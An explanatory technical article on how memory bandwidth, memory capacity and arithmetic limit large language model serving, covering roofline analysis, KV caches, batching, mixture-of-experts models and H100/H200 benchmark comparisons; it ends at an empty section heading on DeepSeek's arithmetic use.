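# Memory bandwidth and capacity as limits on AI deployment

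## How a model is served and what can run short

Memory bandwidth and memory capacity are two of the hardware limits on how many people and programs can use large language models at once. A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies run these models for customers on specialised processors in data centres, which is called serving or inference. Each processor has a maximum rate of arithmetic, a fixed amount of memory (its capacity), and a maximum rate at which it can move data from that memory to its arithmetic units (its bandwidth). Which of these limits is reached first affects the cost of an answer and how many users a given number of chips can support.

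### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A model consists mostly of weights (also called parameters), which are numbers set during training that the model multiplies with the data it processes. Seventy billion weights take up 70 gigabytes at 8 bits (one byte) each, or 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The model processes and generates text as tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word.

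Serving a request has two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the input tokens in parallel. In decode, it generates the output tokens one at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes prefill as often limited by arithmetic and decode as limited by memory. The difference comes from how many times the chip uses each weight after reading it from memory. Prefill on a 2,000-token prompt uses each weight 2,000 times per read, while decode for a single conversation uses it only once, so the chip has to read the whole model again for every new token.

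Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives figures for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 NVIDIA chips. Prefill of an 8,000-token prompt takes about 1 millisecond of arithmetic per user. Reading the weights takes 0.9 milliseconds regardless of the number of users, and moving each user's other data adds almost nothing. With a hundred users, the rack spends about 100 milliseconds on arithmetic and about 1 on moving data. Writing 1,000 tokens of output, by contrast, requires reading the weights a thousand times, which takes 868 milliseconds even for a single user.

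Decode would be slower still if the model had to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. For each token it has seen, every layer of the model computes a key and a value, which are lists of numbers that later tokens consult to work out which earlier text matters to them. (Engineers call this consulting "attention".) The serving software stores these lists in the KV cache, so the model never has to compute them twice. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the size:

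KV cache in bytes = 2 × bytes per number × numbers per head × key-value heads × layers × tokens

The 2 accounts for keys and values, and a "head" is one of several attention units that work in parallel in a layer. The last factor, the length of the conversation, matters most because the cache grows in proportion to it. Patel and Singh (2026) calculate in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that the cache for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, takes up 1.3 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes at 128,000, with 16-bit numbers.

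Operators serve conversations in batches so that each reading of the weights serves many of them. At every decode step, the chip reads the weights once and applies them to one token from each conversation in the batch. The batch size is the number of conversations that share this reading. Each conversation also has its own KV cache, and the chip must read every cache in the batch.

Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which store many blocks of weights (experts) and use only a few of them for each token. According to *Potential Applications of HBF in LLM Serving Systems* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 stores 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro stores 1.6 trillion and uses 49 billion. The operator has to keep every expert in memory because the next token may need any of them. Each expert also processes only part of the batch, so it takes more simultaneous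 users to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy.

### The roofline rule

AI processors hold the weights and the KV cache in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor on a thin silicon wiring layer (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). Capacity is how many bytes the stacks hold, and bandwidth is how many bytes they deliver per second. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of capacity and 3.35 terabytes per second of bandwidth.

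Arithmetic has a similar pair of units, which people often confuse. FLOP measures the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s measures how many are done per second. Training Llama 3 70B took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Patel and Singh's estimate. A single H100, at its full 16-bit rate of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, would need some 200 years to do that. Legal thresholds for training are set in total FLOP, while chip specifications list FLOP/s. Neither figure depends on the chip's memory capacity or bandwidth.

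The standard way to relate arithmetic to memory comes from Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*. They take the number of operations a program performs per byte it fetches from memory, which the language-model literature mostly calls arithmetic intensity, and bound the program's speed by

attainable FLOP/s = the lesser of (peak FLOP/s) and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

A program with low intensity is memory-bound, meaning that bandwidth limits its speed and arithmetic units sit idle. One with high intensity is compute-bound, or limited by the chip's arithmetic rate. The two limits meet at an intensity called the ridge point, which equals peak FLOP/s divided by bandwidth. Williams and colleagues compared two AMD processors with the same memory bandwidth. The newer one had slightly more than four times the arithmetic rate, which moved the ridge point from 1.0 to 4.4 operations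 per byte. A program that performs 2 operations per byte is therefore compute-bound on the older chip and memory-bound on the newer one.

On current AI chips the ridge point is in the hundreds. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, put it at about 591 for the H100, 584 for NVIDIA's later B200 and 626 for Google's TPU v7, all for 8-bit arithmetic. Their paper argues for a rival chip design, but these ratios follow directly from the manufacturers' own specifications. (The comparison with 2009 is loose, since Williams and colleagues counted operations on 64-bit numbers.)

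### A 70-billion-parameter model on an H100

Take a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights that uses all of them for every token. NVIDIA's headline rate for 8-bit arithmetic on the H100 is 3,958 teraFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second), but according to a footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet, this assumes "sparsity", a mode that skips zeros arranged in a fixed pattern. Yuan and Long point out that deployed language models do not use this mode. Without it, the rate is half that, about 1,979 teraFLOP/s.

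Reading 70 gigabytes at 3.35 terabytes per second takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token is one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 140 billion FLOP, which takes about 0.07 milliseconds. With a single user, the arithmetic units are busy about 0.3 percent of the time. Each additional user adds 0.07 milliseconds of arithmetic but doesn't require reading the weights again, so the two times become equal when about 295 users share each reading.

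| Users in the batch | Time per decode step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, whole chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 ms | 48 | 48 |
| 100 | 21 ms | 48 | 4,800 |
| 295 | 21 ms | 48 | 14,100 |
| 590 | 42 ms | 24 | 14,100 |

The roofline gives the same answer. At 8 bits, each user adds 2 operations per byte of weights read, so reaching 591 operations per byte takes about 295 users. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, writes the general formula as b\* = p × C ÷ (2 × B), where b\* is the best batch size, p the bytes per weight, C the peak FLOP/s and B the bandwidth. The formula doesn't include the number of weights, so a dense model a tenth the size needs just as many users. Increasing the batch size up to b\* lowers the operator's cost per token without slowing generation. Beyond b\*, it makes every user wait longer and no longer lowers the cost.

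Real chips reach neither peak. When Epoch AI fitted its model of serving to 111 benchmark runs, it found that chips achieved about 65% of peak arithmetic and 30% of peak bandwidth. The bandwidth figure also accounts for time that chips spend communicating with each other. If those fractions held here, the balance would move from 295 users to about 640. That agrees with a rule of thumb from Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, a 2026 blackboard lecture. Pope, who runs a chip start-up, advises doubling or tripling the theoretical batch.

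The much larger omission is the KV cache. The weights leave only 10 gigabytes free on the H100. Using the Llama 3 70B figure, each 4,000-token conversation needs 1.3 gigabytes of cache, so the chip has room for seven users and cannot hold the batch of 295.

Spreading the model over eight H100s provides enough memory for 295 such conversations, but reading that memory still takes longer than the arithmetic. The caches total roughly 400 gigabytes, nearly six times the size of the weights. At each step, the eight chips need about 17 milliseconds to read the weights and caches, but only 2.6 milliseconds for the arithmetic. Adding users would not close this gap, because each user's cache takes one chip 0.4 milliseconds to read, while the arithmetic for that user takes it only 0.07 milliseconds. On these assumptions, arithmetic cannot be the limit at any batch size once conversations exceed roughly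 700 tokens.

That conclusion depends heavily on the size of the cache, which model designers can change. Storing the cache at 8 bits halves its size and doubles the break-even length. How To Scale Your Model works through an older model, LLaMA 2-13B, on eight Google chips at 8,192 tokens per conversation. If we ignore whether the caches fit in memory, a batch of 240 yields at most 964 tokens per second, and a cache one fifth the size raises that limit to 4,529. The 70-billion example is therefore useful for learning the mechanism, but it is a poor guide to what any particular operator's chips are doing.

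Within a single decode step with large batches on a well-tuned system, multiplying by the weights is compute-bound while the attention read stays memory-bound, as *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) assumes in its timing model. *How To Scale Your Model* derives why attention stays memory-bound. If T new tokens attend to S stored ones, the arithmetic intensity of ordinary attention is ST ÷ (S + T). In prefill S equals T, so the intensity is half the prompt length and soon passes the ridge point. In decode T is 1, so the intensity is about 1 regardless of conversation length or batch size.

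Capacity and bandwidth are easy to confuse here because they interact. Capacity limits how many caches fit, and therefore how large the batch can be. For mixture-of-experts models, *Heterogeneous LLM Serving with General-Purpose Processing-Near-Memory for Retrieval-Based Sparse Attention* (2026) concludes that capacity limits throughput before arithmetic does. *OpWeave* (2026) adds that long contexts, by shrinking the batch, can keep even the multiplication by weights memory-bound. An operator in that position would measure a shortage of bandwidth but could partly relieve it by buying more capacity.

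If an operator fills a larger memory with more conversations and the bandwidth stays the same, every step takes longer because the chip has more data to read. Pope divides capacity by bandwidth to get the time a chip needs to read its entire memory once, which is about 15 milliseconds for NVIDIA's Rubin generation. The same calculation gives about 24 milliseconds for the H100.

### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

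The discussion so far covers what limits one decode step on one chip. An engineer can determine this limit with a roofline analysis, given the model, the batch size and the length of the conversations.

An operator's cost per token depends on what it chooses to sell, and includes the cost of prefill and quiet hours as well as decode. Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, cites coding tools with a fast mode that delivers tokens 2.5 times as quickly for six times the price. Pope attributes this mainly to smaller batches, which leave more arithmetic capacity idle at the customer's expense. An operator can reduce idle capacity by running one user's prefill during another's decode (chunked prefill), so that arithmetic and memory are busy together. If users send long prompts and want short answers, arithmetic might account for most of a company's costs even if memory limits the speed of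 every decode step.

The world's total serving capacity depends on what factories and power companies can deliver. Every H100 needs its HBM whether or not its work is memory-bound, so an HBM shortage could limit the number of chips even if every chip used its arithmetic fully. Every chip could also be memory-bound while HBM was plentiful and electricity was scarce. Patel and Singh conflate limits on supply with limits on each chip's speed when they take the HBM shortage that began in 2025 as a sign that memory is the binding constraint "both economically and technically". The shortage is evidence about what factories can produce, but it is little evidence about what limits an H100 during a decode step.

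Much of the disagreement about memory comes from people answering different versions of the question. Ma and Patterson, both at Google, hold that memory is the main limit because decode is inherently memory-bound, and that long contexts, reasoning and mixture-of-experts models are making it more so. Others hold that arithmetic is the main limit once models are served at scale. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) supports part of their case, arguing that compressed KV caches permit much larger batches. A third group looks beyond the individual chip and holds that packaging, logic or power will limit deployment first. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), for example, identifies the supply of advanced logic wafers from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as the leading candidate, followed by memory.

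## The case that memory sets the limit

Ma and Patterson make the case for memory most directly, writing that "the primary challenges are memory and interconnect rather than compute" (interconnect is the links between chips). They review recent developments in language models and mark which part of the hardware each one strains. Mixture-of-experts models need more memory capacity and bandwidth. So do long contexts, models that generate images, audio and video as well as text, and reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate text before they answer. Only diffusion models, which produce a whole output at once and refine it over several passes, mainly need more arithmetic. These are the judgements of two hardware specialists, and the paper does not support them with measurements.

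Interconnect is part of this case because much of the traffic between chips comes from a lack of memory. If a model doesn't fit on one chip, the operator has to split it across several, which then exchange results many times per token. These messages are small during decode, so the link's latency matters more than its bandwidth. Ma and Patterson expect that more memory per chip would also reduce this latency, since fewer chips could hold the same model.

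They also attribute the mismatch to how chips were developed. Manufacturers designed their main AI chips for training and sold scaled-down versions for inference. Training processes many tokens in parallel, so it resembles prefill, and a chip that suits it has far more arithmetic capacity than decode can use. In *FengHuang*, a Microsoft Research report, Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) estimate that decode in the open model Qwen3 moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill. They simulated four chips attached to a large shared memory and found that these matched or beat an ordinary server with eight chips. If that holds on real hardware, half of the ordinary server's arithmetic capacity was unnecessary. However, their design also makes communication between chips 16 to 70 times faster, so the result isn't due to memory alone.

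### Why a larger batch does not cure decode

The obvious answer to all this is batching, and Ma and Patterson accept that it makes decode less memory-bound. How far it can go depends on the KV cache. Suppose b conversations share a decode step. The chip reads W bytes of weights once, plus K bytes of cache for each conversation, and performs about two operations per conversation for each of the P weights that a token uses. So

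arithmetic intensity = 2Pb ÷ (W + bK)

While b is small, W makes up most of the denominator and intensity rises in proportion to the batch size. As b grows, the caches outweigh the weights and intensity levels off toward an upper limit of 2P ÷ K.

For the previous section's 70-billion-weight model and 4,000-token conversations, the ceiling is about 108 operations per byte, or 18 percent of what the H100 needs. (This leaves out the arithmetic in attention itself, which is small at this length.) A smaller cache per conversation raises the ceiling, while extra capacity only lets the operator get closer to it by holding more conversations.

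### Measurements at large batch sizes

Throughput stops growing beyond some batch size, and many engineers assumed that this was because the chip had become compute-bound. Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Mind the Memory Gap* by recording an H100's activity during each step. They ran four models of 1.3 to 13 billion weights, with 161 tokens of input and 338 of output, and raised the batch size until the memory was full.

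With OPT-2.7B, an older open model from Meta, going from 1 conversation to 256 raised throughput only 34-fold, from 225 to 7,607 tokens per second, even though the chip still had arithmetic capacity to spare. As the batch grew, multiplication by the weights performed more operations per byte, but attention stayed between 0.5 and 1. In the smaller OPT-1.3B, attention rose from about 5 percent of decode time to over 40 percent, while multiplication by the weights fell from around half to under a tenth. At the largest batches, the processor spent more than half of its attention cycles waiting for data.

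The same group repeated the work with newer models and software. Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2026), in *SLIM*, measured the attention step of Mistral-7B at the end of decode:

| Conversations | Tokens in each | Operations per byte | Share of peak bandwidth | Trillion FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 | 3.95 | 28% | 1.8 |
| 34 | 512 | 3.87 | 68% | 4.3 |
| 258 | 512 | 3.96 | 92% | 5.9 |
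| 4 | 16,640 | 3.97 | 87% | 5.6 |

The chip's peak for this kind of arithmetic is 989 trillion FLOP/s, so attention used well under one percent of it even when the memory was nearly saturated.

Mistral-7B performs about 4 operations per byte because four of its attention heads share each stored key and value. Each stored number takes two bytes, and each of the four heads uses it for one multiplication and one addition, for a total of eight operations per two bytes. OPT's heads don't share keys and values, so the same calculation gives the intensity of about 1 from the previous section.

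In the last row of the table, four conversations of 16,640 tokens loaded the memory almost as heavily as 258 short ones. Bandwidth use depends on the total number of stored tokens in the batch, so an operator serving long conversations can reach the limit with only a few users.

Over the whole decode phase, including multiplication by the weights, the chip's matrix units were active less than 30 percent of the time, and memory reads averaged close to 80 percent of peak bandwidth. This result transfers less well to other hardware than the attention result does, because Recasens and colleagues used an unusual H100 with 64 gigabytes of memory and 1.62 terabytes per second of bandwidth, less than half the bandwidth of a standard H100. With 512-token conversations, the formula above gives Mistral-7B a ceiling of about 216 operations per byte. That is 35 percent of what their chip needs for full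 use of its 16-bit arithmetic, but 73 percent of what a standard H100 needs. Attention would be memory-bound on either chip, but the step as a whole would be much closer to a balance between memory and arithmetic on the standard one, at least for conversations this short.

### Arithmetic per unit of bandwidth and per gigabyte

Yuan and Long reduce the mismatch to two ratios that the manufacturer fixes when it designs the chip. Let F be peak arithmetic, B bandwidth and S memory capacity. F/B is the ridge point from the previous section. F/S is the amount of arithmetic that comes with each gigabyte of memory. F/S matters because the model determines how many gigabytes the operator has to buy, and the operator has to buy the accompanying arithmetic whether or not it can use it.

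| Chip | Memory (GB) | F/B (operations per byte) | Users needed to fill the arithmetic | F/S (trillion FLOP/s per GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 80 | 591 | 148 | 12.4 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 141 | 412 | 103 | 7.0 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 180 | 584 | 146 | 12.5 |
| Google TPU v7 | 192 | 626 | 157 | 12.0 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 | 6 | 1 | 2,841 |
| Groq LPU | 0.23 | 9 | 2 | 817 |

F/B uses 8-bit arithmetic and F/S uses 16-bit. The user counts are for a dense model with 4-bit weights. One byte then holds two weights, so each user adds four operations per byte, and 591 ÷ 4 gives 148. The previous section's figure of 295 was for 8-bit weights. Neither count includes the KV cache, so both are best cases.

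Groq and Cerebras avoid the bandwidth problem by keeping all their memory on the processor itself, where it is so fast that one or two users are enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. But this limits capacity. An operator would need some 1,700 Groq chips or nine of Cerebras's dinner-plate-sized processors to hold DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model whose weights take up about 400 gigabytes at 4 bits. Ma and Patterson note that both companies later had to add external memory. These designs are poor evidence that memory has stopped being the constraint, because they replace a shortage of bandwidth with a shortage of capacity.

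An operator with enough short conversations or a lot of prefill may be able to use all the arithmetic capacity that comes with the memory, so a high F/S is not always wasteful. It is most damaging for an operator who needs several chips just to hold a model and has few users.

### DeepSeek-R1 on one eight-chip server

Mixture-of-experts models greatly increase the number of users needed. In DeepSeek-R1, each expert layer has 256 experts and sends every token to 8 of them. If K users share a decode step, each expert processes an average of K × 8 ÷ 256 tokens, or K ÷ 32. The chip still has to read all of that expert's weights, so it does 1/32 as much arithmetic per byte as it would for a dense model with the same batch. Yuan and Long call this the "MoE tax". It raises the number of users needed on an H100 from 148 for a dense model to about 4,700 for DeepSeek-R1.

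Their figures for one and two users show where the penalty comes from. A single user's token requires reading about 18.5 gigabytes of weights at 4 bits. Every token uses the same 8 gigabytes or so of these, and the rest belong to the chosen experts. Two users can share the 8 gigabytes but will mostly need different experts, so the read per token falls only to about 14.5 gigabytes, whereas in a dense model it would halve. Sharing improves with more users. If routing were random, 100 users would together need about 245 of the 256 experts in each layer, and an extra user would add almost no weights to read. But each expert would still process only about three tokens.

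Yuan and Long estimate that a server with eight H100s can hold about 2,200 conversations of 32,000 tokens, which is already short of the 4,700 needed. Their estimate looks about ten times too high. The eight chips have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, and the weights leave 240, which would give each of the 2,200 conversations about 3 kilobytes per token. DeepSeek's compressed cache stores 576 numbers in each of 61 layers, or about 35 kilobytes per token at 8 bits per number. The real limit is probably nearer 200 conversations, which strengthens their conclusion.

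They then estimate how much of the server's arithmetic gets used:

utilisation = 2 × weights used per token × tokens per second ÷ peak FLOP/s

DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion weights per token. In the cited benchmark, eight H100s wrote a total of 620 tokens per second, which comes to 46 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.6 percent of their 16-bit peak of 7,916 trillion. With a single user, it was about 0.03 percent. These figures leave out any arithmetic the server did for prefill. The 620 also comes from one developer's tests with one software package. A better-tuned server might do several times as well, but it would have to do more than a hundred times as well to be compute-bound.

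The paper has a commercial slant. It recommends the HTX-301 from the Taiwanese company Skymizer, which pairs modest arithmetic with large amounts of ordinary memory. Yuan and Long thank Skymizer's chief executive and a product manager for help with the card's configurations, prices and capabilities. In their cost model, generating a million DeepSeek-R1 tokens costs about $12 on the HTX-301, against $21 on an H100 server with 16 users. With a hundred users, the H100 server's cost falls to $9.41, but each user receives only 6 tokens per second. None of this affects the two ratios or the 32-fold penalty. But the 0.6 percent figure is for a single server, and Yuan and Long report that clusters of 96 or more chips recover utilisation of 20 to 25 percent.

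### The H100 against the H200

Comparing NVIDIA's H200 with its H100 is close to a natural experiment, because the H200 is basically the same silicon with better memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hopper H200 breaks MLPerf benchmark record with TensorRT*. The cloud provider Verda lists identical arithmetic rates for the two chips at every precision, but 76 percent more memory capacity and 43 percent more bandwidth for the H200. The H200 would be no faster if arithmetic were the only limit, and 43 percent faster if bandwidth were. A larger gain would suggest that capacity matters too, because more memory allows bigger batches or avoids the need to split the model across chips.

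Two benchmarks include results for both the H100 and the H200. Manufacturers submit their own results to MLPerf Inference, an industry suite, and NVIDIA published its figures for Llama 2 70B in 2024. InferenceX, a public benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, compares chips at equal speed per user. The figures below, starting with those from SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B — H100 vs H200*, are for prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000.

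| Benchmark | Model | Extra tokens per second on the H200 |
|---|---|---|
| MLPerf, both chips at 700 watts | Llama 2 70B | up to 28% |
| MLPerf, H200 at 1,000 watts | Llama 2 70B | 43–45% |
| InferenceX | Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit | 79–115% |
| InferenceX | gpt-oss 120B, 4-bit | 7–12% |
| InferenceX | DeepSeek-R1, 8-bit | 140–391% |

News reports of the MLPerf result led with the 45 percent, which is close to the increase in bandwidth only by coincidence. At equal power the gain was 28 percent, and the rest came from a special cooling system that let the H200 draw 1,000 watts. NVIDIA attributes the improvement to the larger memory, which removed the need to split the model between chips, and to the higher bandwidth, which sped up the memory-bound parts of the work. It adds that the H200 was then compute-bound on this test. So memory limited the H100, but a moderate upgrade was enough to make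 arithmetic the limit. The test puts relatively little demand on memory, because Llama 2 can only handle about 4,000 tokens at a time, which keeps the caches small.

NVIDIA got a similar gain without changing the chip. Its engineers removed weights from Llama 2 70B until the model was 37 percent smaller and fitted on one H100 with its cache. Throughput rose by 33 percent. Here too, the gain can't be credited to memory alone, because the smaller model used the chip's sparsity mode, which also speeds up arithmetic.

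The InferenceX result for Llama 3.3 70B is the best evidence for the memory position. The H200 delivered 79 percent more tokens per chip than the H100 when each user received 38 tokens per second, and more than twice as many at 58 and 78. The H200's extra bandwidth alone can't explain these gains. The 8-bit weights leave 10 gigabytes free on a single H100 and 71 on a single H200, so the H200 has seven times as much room for conversations with only 76 percent more memory. At 38 tokens per second, the H200 system was serving about 32 users at once and the H100 system about 20.

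The same figures give a rough estimate of how much of each chip's arithmetic capacity was used. Processing or generating one token with this model takes about 140 billion FLOP, so the H100's 1,848 tokens per second use about 13 percent of its 8-bit peak, and the H200's 3,310 use about 23 percent. InferenceX's totals must include input tokens, since 20 users at 38 tokens per second account for only 760 output tokens per second. Most of the tokens therefore went through prefill, which uses arithmetic efficiently, and this makes the low utilisation more striking.

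DeepSeek-R1 shows the largest gain, up to 391 percent, but it is also the hardest to interpret. At 8 bits its weights take up 671 gigabytes. Eight H200s can hold them in their 1,128 gigabytes of memory, but eight H100s have only 640, so the H100 system has to spread the model over more than one server. The gain probably reflects whether the model fits on one server more than any general advantage of extra memory. SemiAnalysis also warns that some of its figures are not directly comparable, because some systems run prefill and decode on separate chips and others do not. Still, an operator who wanted to serve this model in 2025 faced that capacity limit.

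The smallest gain was the 7 to 12 percent more tokens per chip that SemiAnalysis found for gpt-oss 120B, an open mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI. Its weights take about 60 gigabytes at 4 bits and already fit on one H100, so there was little need for the extra capacity. Arithmetic wasn't the limit either, because the model uses only about 5 billion weights per token, and at 6,362 tokens per second the H100 was running at roughly 7 percent of its peak 16-bit arithmetic rate. Something other than bandwidth, capacity or arithmetic must have taken up much of the time, most likely software or communication between chips.

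Other comparisons also point to software. AIwire (2025) reports that H100 throughput on MLPerf's Llama 2 70B test rose by half in about a year on unchanged hardware. That gain is larger than the one from the H200's memory at equal power. AMD's MI300X has 192 gigabytes of memory, and Yuan and Long's ratios imply that it also has more bandwidth and higher peak arithmetic throughput than the H200. Yet the H200 produced 3.4 to 3.6 times as many tokens per chip in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — H200 vs MI300X*.

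### Single users and software overhead

Software overhead is also the basis of the best experimental objection to the memory position. If bandwidth sets the speed of decode, that speed should rise in proportion to memory bandwidth. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, tested this for a single user, with three models of 7 to 8 billion weights, four NVIDIA chips and contexts from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. Four of the 48 combinations ran out of memory. For each of the other 44, Chen compared the measured time per token with the bandwidth floor, which is the time the chip would need to read the weights and cache at its full rated bandwidth.

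The H100 reached only 19% to 31% of the speed the floor allows, while the L4, a much cheaper chip with about an eleventh of the bandwidth, reached 35% to 81%. With Qwen-2.5-7B and a context of 2,048 tokens, the L4 took 63 milliseconds per token against a floor of 51, and the H100 took 17 against a floor of 4.6. The H100 was therefore less than four times as fast at decode as the L4, despite having about eleven times the bandwidth.

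Chen's explanation is that a decode step consists of nearly 300 small programs, which the server's CPU has to launch one after another. On the L4, each program runs long enough for the CPU to launch the next one in the meantime. The H100 finishes each program sooner and has to wait for the next launch. To test this, Chen used CUDA Graphs, an NVIDIA feature that records the whole sequence once and replays it without the separate launches. This made decode 26 percent faster on the H100, on average over ten sessions, but only 3 percent faster on the L4.

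This supports the explanation, but only for part of the gap. In those sessions the H100's time fell from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds, still more than twice the floor. Launch overhead therefore accounts for about 3 of the 10 milliseconds between the original time and the floor, so Chen goes too far in calling it the binding constraint on the H100. The L4 results are good evidence for the bandwidth account. When Chen shrank the weights to about 4 bits and used software written for that type of chip, decode became 3.6 times faster, close to the fourfold cut in bytes. With two other software packages the gain was 38 percent and 5 percent, so the time saved depended on how well the software could exploit the smaller weights.

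The main reply to Chen is that data centres serve users in batches, so the server incurs the launch overhead once per step, however many users share it. Chen's own measurements show the overhead mattering less with four users on the H100, where the benefit of CUDA Graphs dropped to 11 percent at 2,048 tokens and to 4 percent at 16,384. *SLIM* reports a similar pattern for Mistral-7B, with attention using 28 percent of the bandwidth for 4 short conversations and 92 percent for 258. An H100 that uses far less than its full bandwidth with one user can therefore still reach the bandwidth limit with hundreds. Chen restricts the claim to single-user decode of the kind that robots and vehicles need.

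The reply is weaker for models that do little work per step. In *Mind the Memory Gap*, OPT-1.3B left the H100 idle for 37 percent of the decode time at the largest batch, while the server's CPU prepared the next step. Recasens and colleagues got 34 percent more throughput by running two copies of the model at once, so that one could use the chip while the other waited. For OPT-2.7B the idle share was 23 percent. Large dense models should have much less idle time because each step keeps the chip busy for longer. A model like gpt-oss 120B, which uses only a small part of its weights for each token, may well have more.

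## The case that large operators put their arithmetic to use

Most measurements in the previous section come from a single chip or server, and many cover only decode. A company with millions of customers runs hundreds of chips as one system and also has a lot of prefill to do. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *NanoFlow* that serving at this scale is often compute-bound "when considered as a whole". They accept that attention in decode is memory-bound, but say the rest of the work outweighs it.

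Their argument compares two times for one step of the system:

memory time = memory capacity ÷ bandwidth

arithmetic time = 2 × tokens in the step × weights ÷ peak FLOP/s

The memory time is the longest possible, because it assumes that the operator has filled the memory with conversations and that the chips read all of it once per step. In each step, the chips process one token for each conversation in decode, plus any prompt tokens the operator includes. Each prompt token adds arithmetic, so with enough prefill the arithmetic takes longer than reading the memory.

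Zhu and colleagues checked this with Llama 2 70B on eight A100s, the NVIDIA generation before the H100, with 2,048 tokens per step. By their count, the step needs 114 milliseconds of arithmetic, 45 milliseconds of memory traffic and 31 milliseconds of communication between chips. Attention in decode needs only 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic but 29 milliseconds of memory traffic, so it is heavily memory-bound even though the step as a whole is compute-bound.

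The software ran the operations one after another, with measured times totaling about 225 milliseconds, and the arithmetic units were mostly idle during attention and communication. Three widely used serving programs reached only 22 to 38 percent of the throughput that the arithmetic units would allow. NanoFlow splits each batch into smaller ones and runs attention for one while multiplying by the weights for another. This raised throughput to 68.5 percent of that limit for Llama 2 70B, and to 50–72 percent across the models tested.

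Keeping the arithmetic units busy is harder on newer chips than on the A100. The A100's ridge point for 16-bit arithmetic is about 156 operations per byte, compared with 295 for the H100. On eight H100s, the same step would need about 36 milliseconds of arithmetic and 27 of memory traffic, a much narrower margin. The conversations were also short, at around 1,400 tokens each, judging by the size of the caches. Fewer long conversations would fit in memory, so the operator would need more prefill to keep the arithmetic units busy.

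### Chunked prefill and separate machines

If a server stops decode to process a new prompt (prefill), everyone already receiving an answer has to wait, sometimes for several seconds. *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that avoids this by cutting the prompt into chunks and adding a chunk to each decode step. The chip has to read the weights for decode anyway, so the chunk uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. With Mistral-7B on an A100, multiplying by the weights took almost as long for one decode token as for 128 prompt tokens.

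Under a limit on delays, Sarathi-Serve handled 2.6 times as many requests as vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, for Mistral-7B, and up to 3.7 times as many for the larger Yi-34B. Part of this gain comes from avoiding long pauses, so it overstates the benefit of using idle arithmetic. *SARATHI* (2023), which describes an earlier version of the method, gives a better idea of that benefit. Chunked prefill made decode up to ten times faster for LLaMA-13B, but total throughput rose by at most a third.

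Many large operators instead run prefill and decode on separate machines. One group of servers processes prompts and sends the finished KV caches over the network to another group, which writes the answers. Prefill can then no longer use the idle arithmetic on the decode chips, but the two phases don't interrupt each other, and the operator can choose a different batch size and number of chips for each. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek all use separate machines in production, combined with experts spread over many chips. Of these companies, DeepSeek has published the most useful figures.

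### Spreading experts over many chips

The previous section estimated that a single eight-chip server has room for perhaps 200 long conversations with DeepSeek-R1. At that load, each expert gets about six tokens per step, far fewer than the 295 needed to keep an H100's arithmetic units busy with 8-bit weights.

Expert parallelism gathers more tokens for each expert by having a large group of chips share one copy of the model. Each chip holds a few experts and receives tokens for them from every conversation in the group. Patel and colleagues point out that 32 chips working this way together read the model's 670 billion weights once per step, or about 21 billion each. Four separate eight-chip servers would read four copies. Storing one copy instead of four also leaves more memory for KV caches, which allows larger batches.

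DeepSeek described its system in a post on 1 March 2025, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*, and Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the details. For decode, DeepSeek spread the experts over 144 H800s in 18 servers. The H800 is a version of the H100 with the same arithmetic rate and memory but less than half the bandwidth between chips, according to the specifications in LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025). DeepSeek added 32 duplicate experts per layer to even out the load, which brought the total to 288, or two per chip. Every chip also holds a shared expert that all tokens use.

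The drawback of this arrangement is the communication it requires. In each expert layer, every token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back. DeepSeek splits the batch in two so that the chips can compute for one half while data for the other half is in transit. Prefill uses a smaller group of 32 chips with nine of these experts each, because a prompt already supplies many tokens at once.

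Over 24 hours at the end of February 2025, each decode server produced an average of 14,800 tokens per second, and each user received 20 to 22 per second. That implies about 700 simultaneous users per server and 12,700 per group of 18. Each expert copy would then get about 350 tokens per step, in two halves of 175. If DeepSeek used speculative decoding, described below, the tokens per step could be up to twice as high. Spreading the experts therefore raised the number of tokens processed each time an expert's weights are read from about 6 to at least 175, more than half the 295 needed.

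### How much of its arithmetic DeepSeek uses

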